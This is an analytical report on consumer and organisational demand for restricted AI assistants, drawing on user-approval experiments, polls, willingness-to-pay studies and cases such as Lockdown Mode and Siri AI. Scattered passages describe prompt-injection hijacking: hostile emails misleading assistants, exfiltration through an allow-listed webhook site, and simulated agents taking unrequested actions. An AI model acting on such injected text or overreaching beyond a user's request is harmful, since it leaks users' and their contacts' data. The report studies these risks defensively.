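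Even an attentive user can't judge some requests from the prompt alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (a few cases involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Because all the reports describe failures, they can't show how often approval works.

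### Requests that ordinary users can understand

Most people who use an assistant for email and shopping are not programmers, and the permission prompts they see can describe an action in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The user's requests required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

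The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an automatic reviewer allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user. People in the third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who decided on every action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, more than four times the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, and still allowed 94% of those the task needed. The two refusal rates come from different people doing different jobs, and Yan's session took only about 11 minutes, but they make it unlikely that users are simply incapable of judging a request. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten did not make people more careful, as the group with fewer prompts refused slightly fewer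 of the unrequested actions, about 54%.

The standing rules worked worst.

| Unrequested action | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

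People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had been approved by a person. Part of the difference in the table comes from selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after random assignment had ended. Even so, a seller that offers detailed permission settings shouldn't assume the settings will protect people.

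The same rules give slight evidence of demand for restraint. Ten of the 35 people banned the assistant from reading private information, more than all the bans on spending, sending and deleting combined. However, none of the tasks in the simulated day needed private information, so the ban didn't interfere with any of them. Some of the ten might have dropped the ban the first time it kept the assistant from finding a booking.

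People are also more likely to refuse a request when they know that the task doesn't require the data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what data it could share with other services. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that the task required it, but refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. They had answered questions about their privacy concerns beforehand and saw warnings with each request, so people in a hurry at home may well share more.

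An assistant's suggestions can sway even experts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical problem with several debatable choices. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. These were choices about method rather than permission requests, and following the agent may have been reasonable. Still, an assistant that explains why it wants to send a file is likely to get more approvals than one that only asks.

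### Earlier evidence from phones and websites

People ignored permission screens long before AI assistants existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions Android listed when they installed an app. In an online survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android users had to accept the whole list or do without the app, so they had little reason to read it. Later versions asked about sensitive permissions one at a time, when an app first needed them.

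*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how closely people follow their stated views on privacy. During a project that gave undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin, the researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza to share. The offer made students more willing to give real addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy. Small obstacles also affected students' choices, since the order in which a web page listed digital wallets influenced which one they picked, even when another protected their privacy better.

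Economists call this gap between attitudes and behaviour the privacy paradox. The pizza result is particularly relevant to assistants because the students gave away someone else's data, much as a person who connects an inbox exposes everyone who has written to them. The students may still have been sincere, because an email address is not very sensitive, and someone might share a friend's address for a pizza but refuse to share the friend's medical history for any reward.

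Apple's App Tracking Transparency produced nearly the opposite behaviour. Since April 2021, an iPhone app has had to ask before it tracks a person across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has one button to allow tracking and one to refuse, and Apple forbids apps to withhold features from people who refuse. Early estimates suggest that most people refused, but they varied widely on how many agreed, partly because analysts counted different apps and users. Flurry put the figure at around 4% in the United States, while AppsFlyer found about 40% among people who saw the prompt.

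So people approve nearly everything a coding assistant asks for, but they will turn down a request when refusing takes one tap and they lose nothing by it. Tracking mainly benefits advertisers, though, while an assistant's request is usually a step in a job the user wants done. Responses to Apple's prompt therefore show that many people would like less data collection, other things being equal, but not how many would give up an automatic refund or a rebooked flight to get it.

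### Defaults and informed demand

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, but this works only if people know their options and the consequences. Most approvals of an assistant's actions don't meet this condition. A user may click "approve" because they judged the action to be safe, trusted the maker, or wanted to finish quickly. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove a seller's claim that customers want fewer limits, or a critic's claim that they don't care about security.

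Defaults make it even harder to infer users' preferences from their behavior. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August, the amount of supervision many users gave it also changed, though their preferences presumably hadn't. If most of them stay in auto mode, they may like it, or they may never open the settings. The popularity of a full bundle with every ability switched on by default is ambiguous for the same reason.

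A seller could test fairly cheaply whether customers' settings reflect preference or the default. It could give half its new customers an assistant that only reads and drafts mail and the other half one that also sends it, then explain the risks plainly and let both groups switch with a single tap. If the groups ended up with similar settings, the choice would reflect preference. If most people kept the setting they started with, the default would explain much of the result, and the seller who set it would bear more of the responsibility for the consequences.

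Frequent prompts about technical commands offer little protection, so a product that relies on them to satisfy Meta's Rule of Two is less secure than it appears. Rare, plainly worded prompts about irreversible actions are more likely to protect users, and Muse takes a similar approach by asking only about sensitive actions. Still, Yan's participants approved about 40% of the unrequested actions even when each was clearly described. An outbound allow-list doesn't depend on anyone's attention, which is a strong reason to prefer it where there are few legitimate recipients.

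## Consumer surveys and purchase experiments

People who approve every permission request might still prefer to buy an assistant that can't send email at all. Opinion polls are the cheapest way to find out, but respondents lose nothing by saying no, and few polls ask what they would give up. In a choice experiment, people choose between imaginary products with different features and prices, which lets researchers estimate how much of one thing people would trade for another. Purchase experiments attach money to the choice and give better evidence of what buyers will pay, but the most detailed one on security was about household devices, not assistants.

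### Polls on spending and messages

In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would be comfortable with an AI shopping agent spending "without your final approval". Fifty-six percent would not let an AI shop for them at all, 24% wanted to approve every transaction, and 10% would let it spend more than $25 on its own.

In October, the market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australians which of ten common tasks they would let an agent do without checking first. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 25% would let it add items to a shopping list and 17% would let it manage a calendar, but only 8% would let it book flights or holidays. Half would allow none of the ten tasks, compared with 40% of the 1,385 Americans who answered the same questions.

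Surveys by companies with an interest in AI shopping report more enthusiasm. Chain Store Age's *Visa* covers Visa's survey of US consumers, and MediaPost's *Study* (2026) covers one by the marketing agency Croud.

| What the AI would do | Who answered | Share willing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a purchase without prior approval | 1,442 Australians | 7% | Laguilles |
| Spend more than $25 without final approval | 1,000 Americans | 10% | YouGov |
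| Spend money on its own without limits | US consumers | 27% | Chain Store Age |
| Negotiate the price of a major purchase without oversight | 1,126 Americans | 28% | YouGov |
| Complete a purchase | US consumers | 38% | Chain Store Age |
| Make purchases on the person's behalf | 1,000 Americans | 42% | YouGov |
| Make purchases on the person's behalf ("open to") | Americans | 69% | MediaPost |

Sampling error is about three percentage points either way for 1,000 people, so it explains very little of this range. Sponsorship may explain some of it, but YouGov alone got 10% and 42% from two samples of the same size. The 10% came from the question about spending without approval, and the 42% came from asking how likely people were to let AI buy things for them, which could include purchases they approve first.

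Wanting to approve an assistant's purchases is different from wanting an assistant that can't make any. Dots and Muse already promise to ask before buying, so a majority could oppose unapproved spending without opposing the products on sale. Most of these polls can't distinguish the two attitudes, but the April question can. In that poll, 56% rejected AI shopping altogether, more than twice the share who asked for approval. That group may include natural customers for a narrower assistant, but some of them probably don't want an assistant of any kind.

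Pollsters ask about email much less often than about money. YouGov's June poll found that 28% of Americans would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages, and reply for them, without human oversight. Of the questions in these polls, this one comes closest to covering the full bundle, because the job involves reading private messages, taking in whatever strangers send, and writing back. The answers don't show whether the other 72% objected to the reading, the replying or the lack of oversight.

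In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,187 British adults which tasks they would never trust AI with, whatever the circumstances, and listed data and action separately. Acting on their behalf without approval for each action was chosen by 72%, financial decisions by 64% and handling sensitive personal data by 63%. Access to private data therefore worries people nearly as much as unapproved action. However, the question attached no price to either, and respondents could choose as many tasks as they liked.

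### Distrust alongside use

Many people who say they distrust AI agents also say they use them. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention tools. It found that 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, yet half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested. At least 18% of respondents must therefore belong to both groups. The survey also found that 32% would share no information with an agent, but they could all be among the 32% who don't use one weekly.

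SEON's 68% is probably too high for agents in the sense used here. In April, YouGov found that only 48% of Americans used any kind of AI weekly. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a September survey of 7,675 US adults by the agency Channel V Media, in which 8% used agentic AI. SEON's respondents may well have counted ordinary chatbots as agents. Opinions also seem loosely held, since 40% of Channel V's sample would let agents act for them but only 18% called agents a good idea.

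General questions about trust are even less informative. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes a survey in which 74% of respondents trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend, but about one in ten trusted an agent to complete transactions without their approval.

Using AI for recipes every day is consistent with keeping it away from a bank account. Researchers quoted by King's College London found that many people in the UK hold positive and negative views of AI at once, and that even the heaviest users are ambivalent. YouGov's British polling is consistent with this. About 59% of adults had used AI at least occasionally in the past year, so if YouGov's two samples, taken four days apart, were both representative, at least 31% of adults had used AI and would never trust it to act without approval.

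People who use AI more are far more willing to delegate to it. In a June YouGov survey, 52% of people who used AI tools at least daily would let AI negotiate a major purchase, compared with 8% of those who never used them. Familiarity may reduce fear, in which case reluctance will fade as assistants spread. But people who were never afraid may also be more likely to use AI. If that explains most of the gap, a large group will stay reluctant and might only accept a narrower product.

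SEON also asked a random half of its sample what would increase their trust. Half of those asked chose human support when something went wrong, 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes and 39% chose strong identity checks. Almost a quarter said nothing would help. People seem to want help after a failure at least as much as a guarantee against one, though SEON wrote the list of options.

### How researchers compute willingness to pay

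A choice experiment can estimate the dollar value consumers place on such preferences. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) recruited 1,999 US adults who had recently used an AI assistant. Each made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans and could decline both. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

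The analysis scores each plan by adding a weight for every feature it has and a weight for every dollar it costs. A statistical model called a conditional logit finds the weights that best fit people's choices. Willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight of one dollar.

Suppose, using invented weights, that freedom from human review adds 0.56 to a plan's score and each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.05. The feature is then worth 0.56 ÷ 0.05 = $11.20 a month. If an ordinary plan costs $20 and an otherwise identical plan without human review costs $25, the second plan scores 0.31 higher (0.56 minus 0.25). The model converts this difference into a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.31), or about 58%, that someone picks the second plan. If the seller charged the full $11.20 extra, or $31.20, the scores would be equal and about half of buyers would pick the ordinary plan,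 so average willingness to pay is not a price everyone would accept.

Zou estimates that people would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. The estimate for avoiding human review was $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive.

These sums are large compared with a $20 subscription, but they are hypothetical. More than 80% of the same users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou thinks ignorance explains this gap better than indifference does, since about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and those who did know used more privacy tools. But they could also have learned the policy by using those tools, since someone looking for a privacy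 setting is likely to come across it.

### The missing experiment on outbound action

None of the three features that Zou priced reduces what the assistant can do. For example, a plan without human review can do everything a plan with it can. The experiment therefore measures demand for better treatment of data, not what people would pay for an assistant that can't send mail or open a link.

No published choice experiment seems to vary private data access and outbound action separately, alongside security and price. The formula above would not suit such a study because it gives each feature a fixed value whatever else the product includes, and sending email is worth far more in an assistant that can also read the inbox. Researchers would have to show people different combinations of the two abilities and add a term to the formula for the extra value of having both. They would also have to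 tell respondents how likely an attack is, since most people do not know.

Professional habit may partly explain the gap. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) notes that conjoint analysis, which includes choice experiments, is common in marketing but not yet a default method in many research groups that study how people use computers. Assistant makers may have run such experiments privately, since companies often use them to decide which features to offer.

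*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared agents with no autonomy, full autonomy, and autonomy that depended on how risky an action was. People who used the risk-dependent agent reported less concern about privacy and more trust than those whose agent had no autonomy, while full autonomy made no significant difference. This is encouraging for products that, like Muse, ask users only about sensitive actions. But the study set no prices. It also measured only how safe people felt, and a user may feel in control of an assistant that an attacker has already taken over.

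The other study, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), put money at stake. In it, 610 people used a simulated online shop that offered AI personalisation, then stated how much they would pay for a label revealing whether future AI systems had data security problems. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers. On average, participants offered slightly more than the label's theoretical value to them.

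A hypothetical case shows how a safety label could have value in theory. Suppose personalisation is worth $5 to a user but has an even chance of causing a leak that costs $8. Someone who uses it without knowing whether it will cause a leak gains $1 on average. Someone with a reliable label uses personalisation only when it is safe, gaining $5 half the time, or $2.50 on average. The label is worth the difference, $1.50.

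*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* contrasts its result with earlier work that found people unwilling to pay much for privacy. The result supports the idea that information asymmetry holds back demand for secure assistants, because buyers paid for information they could trust. However, they paid to learn which systems were safe and were not asked to accept a less capable one.

### Security labels on connected devices

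Researchers have studied internet-connected household devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, much more than AI assistants. Buyers of both face the same information asymmetry.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) reports a choice experiment on security cameras, smart televisions, thermostats and wearable devices. Participants chose one of three versions of a device, or none. The versions differed in price, in whether they carried a security label, and in whether their functions were standard or premium. Cameras cost between £99.99 and £139.99, and the premium version recorded in higher resolution and detected sound and movement. Each participant saw one of seven labels, which included grades like those on energy labels, a seal of approval, and a short list of facts about updates and data sharing.

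People were more likely to choose a device with a security label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They were generally willing to pay the most for premium functions, but with two of the labels they would pay as much for security. This suggests that people value security highly, but the payments were hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would pay in such studies.

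In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to improve on hypothetical surveys by offering choices that participants believed had consequences. In 2021 they told 180 Americans that they were doing market research with a major retailer, and that participants would receive a discount coupon for a new $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. Each participant made a series of choices between two coupons. One choice was between $35 off a device that would never receive security updates and $20 off the same device with automatic updates, so anyone who chose the second coupon was giving up $15 for the updates. The researchers said they would pick one choice at random and honour it, which gave participants good reason to answer truthfully. In fact neither the device nor the coupon existed, and everyone received $10 instead.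 The results are better evidence than a hypothetical survey, but nobody bought anything.

The first phase, with 130 of the participants, priced individual improvements.

| Improvement | Estimated premium on a $60 device |
|---|---|
| Cloud storage without the user's identity instead of with it | $13.31 |
| A password instead of no access control | $12.74 |
| Automatic security updates instead of none | $12.26 |
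| Data shared with nobody instead of with third parties | $11.80 |
| No cloud storage instead of storage with the user's identity | $6.41 |
| Automatic updates instead of manual ones | $5.75 |
| A password plus a second login step instead of a password alone | −$2.63 |
| No cloud storage instead of storage without the user's identity | −$7.54 |

People would pay about a fifth of the device's price for most basic protections. They would pay nothing extra for a second login step, mainly because they found it inconvenient. They also preferred de-identified storage to no cloud storage at all, probably because storage is useful. (The estimates are relative to a comparison worth roughly nothing to people who misunderstood the terms and about $4 to those who understood them. For the second group, the extra login step may have been worth a dollar or so, but removing storage still counted against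 the device.)

Even with short labels, more than half of the participants misunderstood "identifiable" cloud storage, and many of them thought it meant that only the account's owner could log in. In the second phase, 50 new participants were willing to pay significantly more for a device with no label than for one whose label disclosed risky practices, because they assumed the unlabelled device was about average. If labels are voluntary, a seller with poor security therefore does better to leave its device unlabelled.

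Sales records can show whether people act on such preferences in real shops. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, studied device sales and linked higher sales to affordable products with security and privacy information at the point of purchase. They could not establish the cause, and companies that publish such information may also be better at design or marketing. BETA (2025), an Australian government team, found that security labels could improve people's choices of smart devices, but suggested working with a retailer to test the labels on real shoppers.

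### Why device results may not carry over to assistants

A camera with a good security label still records video, but an assistant restricted for safety does less than its rivals, so buyers have to weigh the extra safety against the tasks it can't do. Most of the device experiments don't test this tradeoff. The cloud storage results from Emami-Naeini and colleagues come closest. Participants paid a lot to make cloud storage safer, but wanted compensation for losing it. If buyers of assistants think the same way, they will pay more for an assistant that keeps both private data access and outbound action but resists attack better, and they will expect a discount on one that can't send email.

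In many cases, the choice would depend on how much the user loses by giving up automatic sending. Suppose a user valued protection from a hijacked inbox as highly as Zou's participants valued freedom from human review, at $11.20 a month. That user should give up automatic sending only if it saves them less than $11.20 worth of trouble a month. Someone who sends a few messages a week would lose little by pressing send themselves, but a person running a business from their inbox might lose hours.

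Willingness to pay measures only what the buyer values, so even a perfect purchase experiment would leave out most of the harm to the buyer's contacts. An accurate finding that few people would pay for restraint would therefore not show that society is better off without it.

In other respects, studies of devices may understate the demand for security and privacy in AI assistants. *Security Update Labels* (2019) describes earlier research in which security and privacy mattered to buyers of home cameras and smart thermostats but not to buyers of smart toothbrushes. An assistant with access to email and a bank account is presumably more like a camera. Users also pay for it every month, and its risks grow as they connect more accounts, so a buyer who cared little about security at first might care more later.

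The device evidence suggests that sellers could charge extra for an outbound allow-list that covers a user's regular contacts, but would probably have to discount an assistant that cannot send. Such an allow-list resembles the password on a smart speaker, because it adds protection and rarely gets in the way. An approval prompt before every email is closer to the second login step, and an assistant that cannot send resembles the device with no cloud storage.

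## How restricted versions have fared with customers

A few companies have sold a restricted assistant or offered a restricted setting, and their results might show whether buyers want a discount for giving up features. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the clearest case. Apple went two years without the personal assistant it had promised, and the Swiss company Proton markets its assistant, Lumo, on privacy. None of these cases shows that buyers rewarded restraint, because most lack the necessary figures and Apple, which has plenty, probably wasn't selling restraint.

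### What would count as a reward

Buyers could reward restraint by choosing a restricted version over a fuller one in large numbers, or by paying as much for it even though it does less. They could also keep it after running into its limits, or switch to it after a well-known incident with a rival.

A restricted mode's share of all users can understate its appeal to the people it is meant for. Suppose 1% of an assistant's users face serious attackers, and half of them turn on the mode while nobody else does. Only 0.5% of all users would then have it on, even though half of its intended users chose it.

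Retention is better evidence than first use, because people discover what a restricted assistant can't do only when they ask for it. The people in Yan's experiment who banned access to private information never needed that access, so a market test should follow such people until the ban prevents the assistant from doing something they ask for.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations, including companies, universities and healthcare providers, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting that limits how a prompt injection could carry data out. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the setting changes.

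| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Cannot use the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot fetch files to analyse, but can use files the user uploads |
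| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections; personal finance and shopping agents are unavailable |
| Memory, sharing of conversations, use of chats for training | Unchanged |
| Codex, the coding assistant | Network access unchanged |

These limits are fixed. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's browsing sends no requests outside OpenAI's network, however persuasive a hostile page is. A model that judges each request gives an attacker repeated chances to fool it. If the model wrongly allowed one hostile request in a hundred, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Willison considers it crucial that no AI system decides which requests to allow, because a clever enough attack can subvert it.

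A fixed limit also blocks harmless requests. For example, ChatGPT can't check a live train timetable in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI doesn't promise complete protection, and data could still leak through an app that an administrator has enabled or an unforeseen combination of features.

OpenAI has never presented the mode as a product for the general public. In February it said the mode was for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. When personal accounts got the mode in June, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "not meant for everyone". In the post, quoted by Willison (2026), he says the loss of features will be worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they hold.

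This may well be good advice, but it makes low uptake hard to interpret, because few people will turn on a security setting after its maker has told them they don't need it. Willison infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't provide robust protection against a determined thief. OpenAI's models have become much harder to fool since he wrote that in June, so his point is weaker now, but it still partly holds.

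Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives the number of users. Even a count of accounts would be incomplete, because someone might leave the mode on for months but switch it off for individual chats whenever they had a task that needed the web. The share of chats in which it stayed on, especially those where the user wanted something from the web, would be a much better measure of what people will give up.

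Price doesn't show how much demand there is for the restricted mode either. The mode is available on both free and paid accounts, and customers neither pay extra for it nor get a discount for accepting fewer features.

Lockdown Mode also combines many restrictions. A person who would gladly limit outgoing mail to regular contacts has to give up agent mode, deep research and live web pages as well. Device buyers wanted compensation for losing even one useful function, so low uptake of Lockdown Mode would be weak evidence that customers would reject a milder product. Organisations can tailor the mode more closely because their administrators choose which apps and actions remain available.

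OpenAI launched its "Elevated Risk" labels alongside Lockdown Mode. The labels mark a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser whose network risks the industry hasn't fully dealt with. A developer who turns on internet access in Codex, for example, sees the label with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides its safeguards are good enough.

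Since the labels don't remove any abilities, they can test how customers respond to information about risk, but not whether customers want restricted versions. If people used a feature less after OpenAI labelled it, that would support the theory that buyers underestimate the risk. OpenAI could check this fairly easily by labelling a feature for some users before others.

### Apple's delayed assistant

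In June 2024 Apple showed videos of a more personal Siri that would find information across a person's apps and act on it. In March 2025 it postponed these features, saying they were taking longer than expected. Willison (2025) suspected that security was one reason, because the new Siri would combine private data and actions with messages from strangers.

Apple itself cited quality problems. Willison (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report on an internal meeting at which Siri's chief, Robby Walker, said the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Walker also said competitors might have launched the features "in this state or worse". In an interview for TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the limits of Siri's first design had kept it from reaching the quality customers expected. Apple was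 already working on a deeper redesign.

According to Walker, Apple held back the features because they often didn't work, though a less careful company might have sold them anyway. If Apple had mainly feared hijacking, it could have released the searching features first and added the actions later. It delayed both, which fits a quality problem better than Willison's hunch. Security may still have been an additional reason that Apple preferred not to discuss.

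Apple introduced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it on 14 September, according to Apple's list of announcements. It launched as an English-only beta, as Gizmodo reported, with more languages following on 26 October. Apple's (2026) examples of its uses include finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email, answering questions from the web, and editing and sharing photos. On its product page, Apple also advertises composing, editing and sending messages with Siri.

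Siri AI is therefore a full bundle, though it may be narrower than Dots and Muse. Apple's examples concentrate on finding, writing and sharing things, while Dots and Muse also shop and work in the background. A narrower range would not make Siri AI a deliberately restrained product. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) described Apple as catching up with its own promises while rivals had moved on to agents.

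Apple's privacy design protects users from Apple but does little about a hostile email that Siri reads on their behalf. Apple says that when its servers handle a request, they don't store the user's data or make it accessible to Apple or anyone else, and that outside experts can verify this. The encrypted machine that Meta has promised for Muse offers similar protection and has the same limitation.

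Apple cites the danger of hijacking to justify withholding Siri AI from iPhones, iPads and watches in the European Union, though not from Macs. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. It says regulators would require it to let any rival assistant read and send messages, make purchases and open files without essential protections. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, to be phased in over 18 months, and says the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

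That is Apple's side of the dispute, and Apple has a commercial interest in keeping rivals at a distance. Its warning about hijacked assistants is sound, since researchers have demonstrated such attacks many times, but Apple applies it to other companies' assistants while selling its own elsewhere. The delay is therefore better evidence of a fight over access to the iPhone than of Apple's willingness to give up features for safety.

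### Apple's sales and customer loyalty

The long wait for Siri AI did not visibly hurt Apple's sales. Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the year ending 26 September 2026. Siri AI was on general release for only 13 of those 364 days, so Apple earned nearly all of this without it. In the final quarter, iPhone revenue rose 17.5% to $57.6 billion (Voorhees, 2026). Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, attributed a record number of active devices to customer satisfaction and loyalty.

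These figures make it hard to argue that a phone maker must rush out an assistant to survive, but they don't show that customers wanted a more cautious one. *Apple posts record September quarter under new CEO* (Li, 2026) attributes the growth to strong sales of the iPhone 18 Pro and the Mac, despite price increases, and people who bought the phone may not have cared about Siri.

iPhone owners also didn't have to do without a full bundle. They could install one from another company, such as Muse. Many customers may have been loyal to the phone while getting their assistant elsewhere. Investors evidently still think the assistant matters, because Herrera (2026), in *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*, reports that Apple faced questions about Siri AI after announcing its results.

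The EU delay could eventually provide better evidence. Customers there can buy the same iPhone, but without Siri AI. If EU sales kept pace with sales in similar countries that have Siri AI, the assistant would seem to have little influence on which phone people buy. Apple's published sales for Europe also include India, the Middle East and Africa, so outsiders would need figures for individual countries. Even then, the comparison would measure the effect of Siri AI as a whole, not the effect of its ability to send messages.

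### Lumo and read-only mail

Proton, best known for encrypted email, launched Lumo in July 2025. Proton promised to keep no logs of conversations, to store saved chats in a form it can't read, and not to train models on them. These promises address the worries that Zou put a price on, such as people at the company reading conversations, but they don't stop hostile text from misleading the assistant.

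Lumo was also narrower than ChatGPT agent, which had come out a week earlier. Lumo could search the web and read files its user supplied, but it didn't send email or shop online. People who chose it may have wanted fewer abilities, more privacy from the maker, or another service from a company they already used. Proton had more than 100 million accounts before Lumo existed, so the size of Proton's customer base doesn't indicate how many people wanted a restrained assistant.

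An assistant that can read mail but not send it would be a more direct test. Muse offers this as a permission setting, but Meta's download figures don't count the people who choose it separately. The setting also leaves web browsing on, so people might choose it to avoid embarrassing replies without having considered data theft.

### How the cases score

| Case | Share | Price | Retention | Switching after an incident |
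|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | Unknown, and OpenAI recommends it to few people | No test, because it costs nothing extra | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apple before Siri AI | Record revenue, but from devices and services | Buyers accepted higher prices for new hardware | Record number of active devices | Nothing links sales to an incident |
| Lumo | Unknown | Has a paid version, but people may be paying for privacy | Unknown | Unknown |
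| Muse with read-only mail | Unknown | No test, because Muse is free for most purposes either way | Unknown | Unknown |

Apple has the best results, but they have the least to do with restraint. The other rows are mostly blank, but that isn't evidence that buyers rejected the products. Lockdown Mode, for example, could be popular among journalists and executives without any public record of it.

More user numbers would be of limited help in judging how customers respond to restrictions, because restricted products also differ from their rivals in many other ways. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training Siri AI, so if it becomes popular, people may simply like its answers. If Lumo loses customers, they may have left for a better model rather than because they wanted an assistant that could send email.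 A trusted brand or a low price can also keep customers using a weak product for a while.

Lockdown Mode avoids most of these problems because users who turn it on keep the same model, brand and price. But they are likely to be more cautious than other users, or to have more to lose, so comparing the two groups directly would still be misleading.

OpenAI could measure the mode's effect on renewals by inviting a random half of its users to try it. Suppose 10% of the invited group turned it on, compared with 2% of the others, and the invited group's renewal rate was 0.4 percentage points lower. The invitation persuaded an extra 8% of the group to use the mode, so using it lowered each of those people's chance of renewing by an average of 0.4 ÷ 0.08, or five percentage points. If renewals rose instead, that would be evidence that customers reward restraint. The method assumes that the invitation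 affects renewals only by getting people to use the mode, which would be false if a frightening invitation drove away people who never turned it on.

### Restraint as an option and as a default

An option such as Lockdown Mode lets people with the most to lose accept the inconvenience while everyone else keeps their features. How much harm it prevents depends on who turns it on. Suppose 1% of users turn it on, and it stops 95% of the harm they would otherwise suffer. If they are typical users, it prevents 0.95% of all harm. If they are prominent targets who would otherwise suffer 20% of the harm, it prevents 19%. A milder default that stopped 30% of everyone's harm would still prevent more, and would protect people who never open the settings.

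An option also does nothing for the user's contacts unless the user turns it on.

Anthropic has built some fixed limits into Claude by default, such as the rule about which web addresses it may open and Claude Cowork's outbound allow-list. Most customers will rarely notice them. These limits resemble the mild protections that device buyers were willing to pay for, and they inconvenience customers much less than Lockdown Mode does.

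A default still has to be well designed. Google's coding tool, Antigravity, also restricted its browser to a list of approved sites, but Willison reports that the list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and record whatever is sent to it. A user would have had to inspect the list and know what that site was for to see the problem.

Default limits produce even less market evidence than optional ones. Customers who don't know about a rule can't choose a product because of it, and they won't complain when a rival lacks it. If Claude keeps its customers, that shows they tolerate its limits, but not that they would pay for them.

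## Organisations as buyers and procurement rules

A company that buys assistants for thousands of employees can judge limits on what an assistant may read and send better than a person paying for one subscription. Its security staff can inspect an allow-list, its lawyers can write the limits into a contract, and it can refuse to buy if the seller won't agree. It also owns many of the files that a hijacked assistant would leak. Organisations should therefore be the buyers most likely to favour assistants with tighter limits. So far they have been quick to ban risky assistants, but there is little evidence that they buy more limited ones instead.

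### Why an organisation might choose differently

Suppose a thorough security test of an assistant costs $50,000. No consumer would pay that, but for a company with 5,000 employees it comes to $10 per employee. If a subscription costs $20 a month per person, the company would pay the seller $1.2 million a year, so the seller has good reason to answer the company's questions.

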